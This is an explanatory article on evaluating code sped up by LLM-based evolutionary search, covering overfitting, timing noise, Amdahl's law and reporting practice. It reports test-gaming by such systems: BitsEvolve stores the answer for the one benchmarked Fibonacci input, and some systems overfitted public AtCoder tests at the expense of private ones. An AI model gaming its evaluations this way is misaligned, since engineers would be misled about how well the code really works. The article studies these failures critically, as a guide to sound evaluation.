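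Claude's sampling kernel has versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. A problem with 24 dimensions goes to the version for 32, which reads eight entries too many and returns samples with the wrong statistics, without an error message. Gemini and GPT-5.5 both kept a slower general version for other dimensions. GPT-5.5 also happened to write a special version for 24, so its 18.6 is weak evidence of its speed at, for example, 20 dimensions.

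Results close to 1, such as 0.97 or 1.16, could easily be noise. On a heat-flow task, neither Claude nor GPT-5.5 found anything better than the starting kernel, so the starting kernel was the winner for both. On the new size, the benchmark measured it at 0.86 and 0.82 times its own speed. The benchmark's developer had timed everything in one session because measurements could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, but evidently a good deal of noise remained. The collapse to 0.23 and the gains near 3 are far too large for noise of this size to explain.

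The two columns also differ for a reason unrelated to fit, since the first averages three input sizes and the second covers only one. A kernel that helps most on large inputs will seem to lose its advantage if the new input is small. Reporting the speedup for each size would separate the effect of input size from the effect of fit. Only the Fourier transform is tested at a new size outside the range used in the search, so the other nine tests are comparatively easy.

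Programming contests provide similar evidence, although their scores measure solution quality, not speed. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winners of searches on problems from AtCoder, a contest site, using its private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the public score improved at the expense of the private one. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private result rose by 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. There were only 30 pairs of runs and problems across all four systems, so 30% may be just two or three problems, and the figures do not show which system overfits more.

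### One scene and one graphics card

Hu and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels*, tested an evolved program on new inputs and new machines. Gaussian splatting draws a three-dimensional scene from many soft, coloured blobs. Hu and Zhou used OpenEvolve to speed up the kernel that blends the blobs into an image. DeepSeek R1 wrote the code, and GPT-5 suggested optimisations based on measurements from a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. A single evaluation could take more than ten minutes, so the search used only one image of one room, on an NVIDIA RTX 4060.

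| Test of the best program | Speedup over the original |
|---|---|
| Image used in the search | 1.68 |
| Various scenes, same card | 1.38 on average, 1.42 at most |
| Five scenes, three other NVIDIA cards | At least 1.30 |
| Hu and Zhou's own hand-written version, various scenes | 1.39 on average |

On other scenes, the program kept about three fifths of its original gain, which made it as fast as the experts' version. Hu and Zhou attribute the loss to overfitting. A lucky timing on the original image could also have contributed, and timing the winner there again would have shown how much.

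The gain carried over well to the other cards, but a data-centre chip could behave differently. The image divides into 1,617 blocks of work, and the RTX 4060 processes 144 at a time, so it needs 12 rounds. Some blocks take much longer than others, but the differences even out over 12 rounds. Hu and Zhou calculate that an NVIDIA A100 would need fewer than three rounds, so part of the chip might be idle while the slowest blocks finish. An optimisation that ignores this imbalance could help much less on an A100.

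### Constants that fit one machine

Programs often contain numbers, such as block sizes and thresholds, whose best values depend on the machine and the workload. A study by Pelleriti and colleagues suggests that evolutionary search spends much of its effort on such numbers. The study covers 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rewrites per run. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 200 edits. Adjusting constants was the most common type. Edits that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times as high. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier.

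The researchers then tested how much of a run's progress could come from tuning alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, froze their structure and adjusted only their constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose which values to try next. With 24 evaluations each, tuning improved 22 of the programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. On the mathematical tasks, 13 of 15 tuned programs matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In the most extreme case, the search reached 0.521 after 100 rewrites, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886.

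This shows that ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the late search on these tasks, but it doesn't prove that the late edits were all tuning. Some programs from the middle of a run may already have been close to the final score, and nobody tuned the final programs for comparison. Also, none of the tasks were scored on runtime. Still, a separate tuning step takes little enough effort to try before freezing a fast program, though noisy timings can make a poor setting look good. If step 4 shows that the gain shrinks on another type of machine, the engineer can retune the constants there and test that version on fresh workloads before giving up on the program.

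### When a narrow program is acceptable

A program that is fast only on certain inputs may be what a company needs. In *From hand-tuned Go to self-optimizing code*, Miretskiy, Nalla and colleagues describe two such programs at Datadog, a company that monitors other companies' software. One cleans up text labels. Its original version checked every label for rare characters and corrupt data, but measurements in production showed that fewer than 3% of labels contained anything other than plain English characters, and less than 0.01% of those were invalid. The engineers added a quick route for plain labels and kept the full checks for the rest, which made the function more than 90% faster.

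The other program came from BitsEvolve, Datadog's evolutionary search system. The engineers had asked it, for fun, to speed up the calculation of Fibonacci numbers, and the test used only the 42nd number. BitsEvolve produced a program that returns the stored answer for 42 and uses the old slow method for every other input.

Both programs treat one case quickly and send the rest to slower code, and both are correct on every input. They differ in whether the quick case is common in practice, which can be learned from production data but not from the code. Datadog's engineers chose not to deploy an evolved version of another function, MergeTags, because they did not trust its benchmark. They then recorded how the function behaved in production and built new benchmarks from the recorded data.

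By this standard, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform is legitimate for a user who only needs lengths of 32, 64 and 128. A few lines of code that send all other lengths to the original kernel would make it safe for everyone. Claude's sampling kernel is unacceptable as it stands, because it gives a wrong answer on inputs it should either handle correctly or reject. An engineer should write down which inputs the program has to handle, and how fast, before the search begins, because without that record it is tempting to describe any failure afterwards as specialisation.

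### Why a faster part may save little

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a system. If the part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the rest still takes 1 − p and the part now takes p/s:

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

share of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

The saving can never exceed p, the function's share of the total running time. If that share is 5%, doubling the function's speed saves 2.5% of the total, and making it a hundred times as fast saves 4.95%.

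Solving the second formula for p gives the share that a published result implies. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication kernel was 23% faster on average and reduced the training time of Google's Gemini by 1%. A speedup of 1.23 removes 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7% of the kernel's time, so the kernel must have taken 1%/18.7% = 5.3% of training time. Datadog's engineers made a label-validation function 25% faster, and the services that use it needed 0.75% less processor time. They made this change by hand, and BitsEvolve later wrote an identical version after they explained the key idea in its prompt.

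| Program | Gain in the part | Saving in the whole | Implied share if the speedup is 1.23 or 1.25 | Implied share if the part takes 23% or 25% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | 23% | 1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Datadog's function | 25% | 0.75% | 3.75% | 3.0% |

The last two columns differ because "25% faster" can mean either a speedup of 1.25 or a runtime that is 25% lower. The two readings differ more for larger gains. Datadog's function for cleaning labels took 4.5% of a service's processor time before it became "more than 90% faster". If that means 90% less time, the saving is about 4% of the service's total, but if it means a speedup of 1.9, the saving is only 2.1%. Rounding also makes the AlphaEvolve figure uncertain. At a speedup of 1.23, a true saving between 0.5 and 1.5% would imply a share between 2.7 and 8%.

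Whatever the exact share, further work on AlphaEvolve's kernel could save at most a few more per cent of training time. Such small savings may still be valuable. Gemini's training uses so much computing that 1% of it is a large amount, and Datadog expected its 0.75% to save tens of thousands of dollars a year.

The law can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Datadog reports that rewriting one checksum function cut a data path's use from spikes of about 1,000 processor cores to a steady 30, a drop of 97%. Either the function took at least 97% of the processing during those spikes, or something else changed too. Average use must have fallen by less than 97%, because the comparison is between the earlier peaks and the later steady level.

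Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a program run one after another and do not affect each other. If a kernel runs while the system waits for data from the network, speeding it up may save no time. A lookup table can make one function faster but slow down others by pushing their data out of the cache. Lower processor use saves money only if the company runs fewer machines, which is why Datadog concentrates on services that add and remove machines automatically.

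The last check therefore has to measure the system itself. With 3% noise, detecting a 1% gain takes about 140 runs of each version. No company would repeat a full training run that often, but a company can time thousands of individual training steps, or install the new program on a random half of its servers and compare them with the rest. Google's job scheduler went through all the stages, and measurements after installation confirmed the simulator's results. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's entire fleet.

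### Choosing targets by time saved

Amdahl's law is just as useful before a search, when an engineer is deciding which function to work on. Suppose a system has three slow functions and the engineer can estimate how much a search would speed up each one.

| Function | Share of total time | Expected speedup | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 1% | 90 | 0.99% |
| Parsing | 10% | 2 | 5.0% |
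| Comparison | 40% | 1.2 | 6.7% |

Ranking the functions by speedup gives the opposite order to ranking them by time saved. The engineer usually can't predict the speedups, but a profiler shows her each function's share of the runtime, which is the most that optimizing it could save.

*CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Salesforce that makes this choice automatically. The system extends OpenEvolve with profiles of running Java programs. A function becomes a target if its cumulative runtime exceeds one threshold or its number of calls exceeds another. The search may change only the target, but the prompt also includes the functions that call it and the functions it calls.

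The runtime threshold comes close to choosing by potential savings, but the threshold on calls can select functions with little time to save. Ten million calls of 20 nanoseconds add up to only 0.2 seconds, less than a single call to many slow functions. If cumulative runtime includes time spent in other functions, as it does in many profilers, a function that merely calls a slow one can also look like a good target. An engineer could correct both problems by ranking functions by the total time spent in their own code.

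Borra and colleagues tested the system on seven functions that were called often and were slow on each call. They timed the results on recorded production traffic and report an average speedup of 15.22. One function, with a speedup of 90.34, accounts for most of this, and the other six average 2.7. If all seven had originally taken the same total time, the overall speedup would be 2.0. Each figure is also an average over searches with four language models, so none is the speedup of a single program that could be installed.

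The function with the largest speedup filters one list by another. The old code compared every item in the first list with every item in the second, while the new code looks items up in a hash set, which finds them almost immediately. For two lists of 1,000 items, this replaces up to a million comparisons with about 2,000 steps, but for lists of three items it might save nothing. The speedup of 90 therefore depends on how long the lists in Salesforce's traffic are. The selection rule takes account of seconds, and the profiles it uses contain the times needed to calculate the functions' shares of total runtime. But the paper gives neither these shares nor a saving for the whole system, so readers cannot calculate how many seconds the search saved.

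### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a result, using candidate B on the company's servers as the example. The figures are again invented.

| Item | Example | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute times | 28 ms before, 20 ms after | Calculate any relative measure and check the times against the hardware |
| Speedup | 1.40 | Compare the programs at a glance |
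| Baseline | Version 3.2 of the company's program, with its usual compiler settings | Judge how hard it was to beat |
| Hardware and software | Processor model, clock speed, compiler and library versions | Repeat the test, or explain a different result |
| Workloads | 1,000 customer lists from outside the search | Decide whether they resemble her own |
| Repeats | 20 restarts, with both programs timed in each | Judge the noise |
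| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 1.37 to 1.43 | Tell a real gain from a lucky one |
| Candidates tried | 1,200 in three runs, with one winner tested | Judge the cost of the search and the scope for luck |
| Effect on the system | Nightly job reduced from 280 to 272 seconds | Decide whether the change is worth making |

With 3% noise in each timing, 20 pairs give a standard error of 0.95%, and the interval in the example extends about two standard errors on either side. This interval covers only measurement noise. The variation between customer lists can be larger, so the report should also give the slowest and fastest results, including any list on which B is slower than the original.

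Published reports seldom contain all of this. Novikov and colleagues report how much AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel and shortened training, but not the runtimes or the uncertainty. For another routine, which included FlashAttention, they report a speedup of 32% for the central kernel and 15% for the steps before and after it. Without the runtimes, a reader knows only that the whole routine became between 15 and 32% faster. *Metal-Sci* describes its chip, input sizes, repeats and number of candidates in enough detail for a reader to discover that measurements of the same kernel differed by up to 18%.

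If the engineer tests the winners of several runs on the same new lists, she should either report all the results or time her chosen program again on lists she has not yet used.
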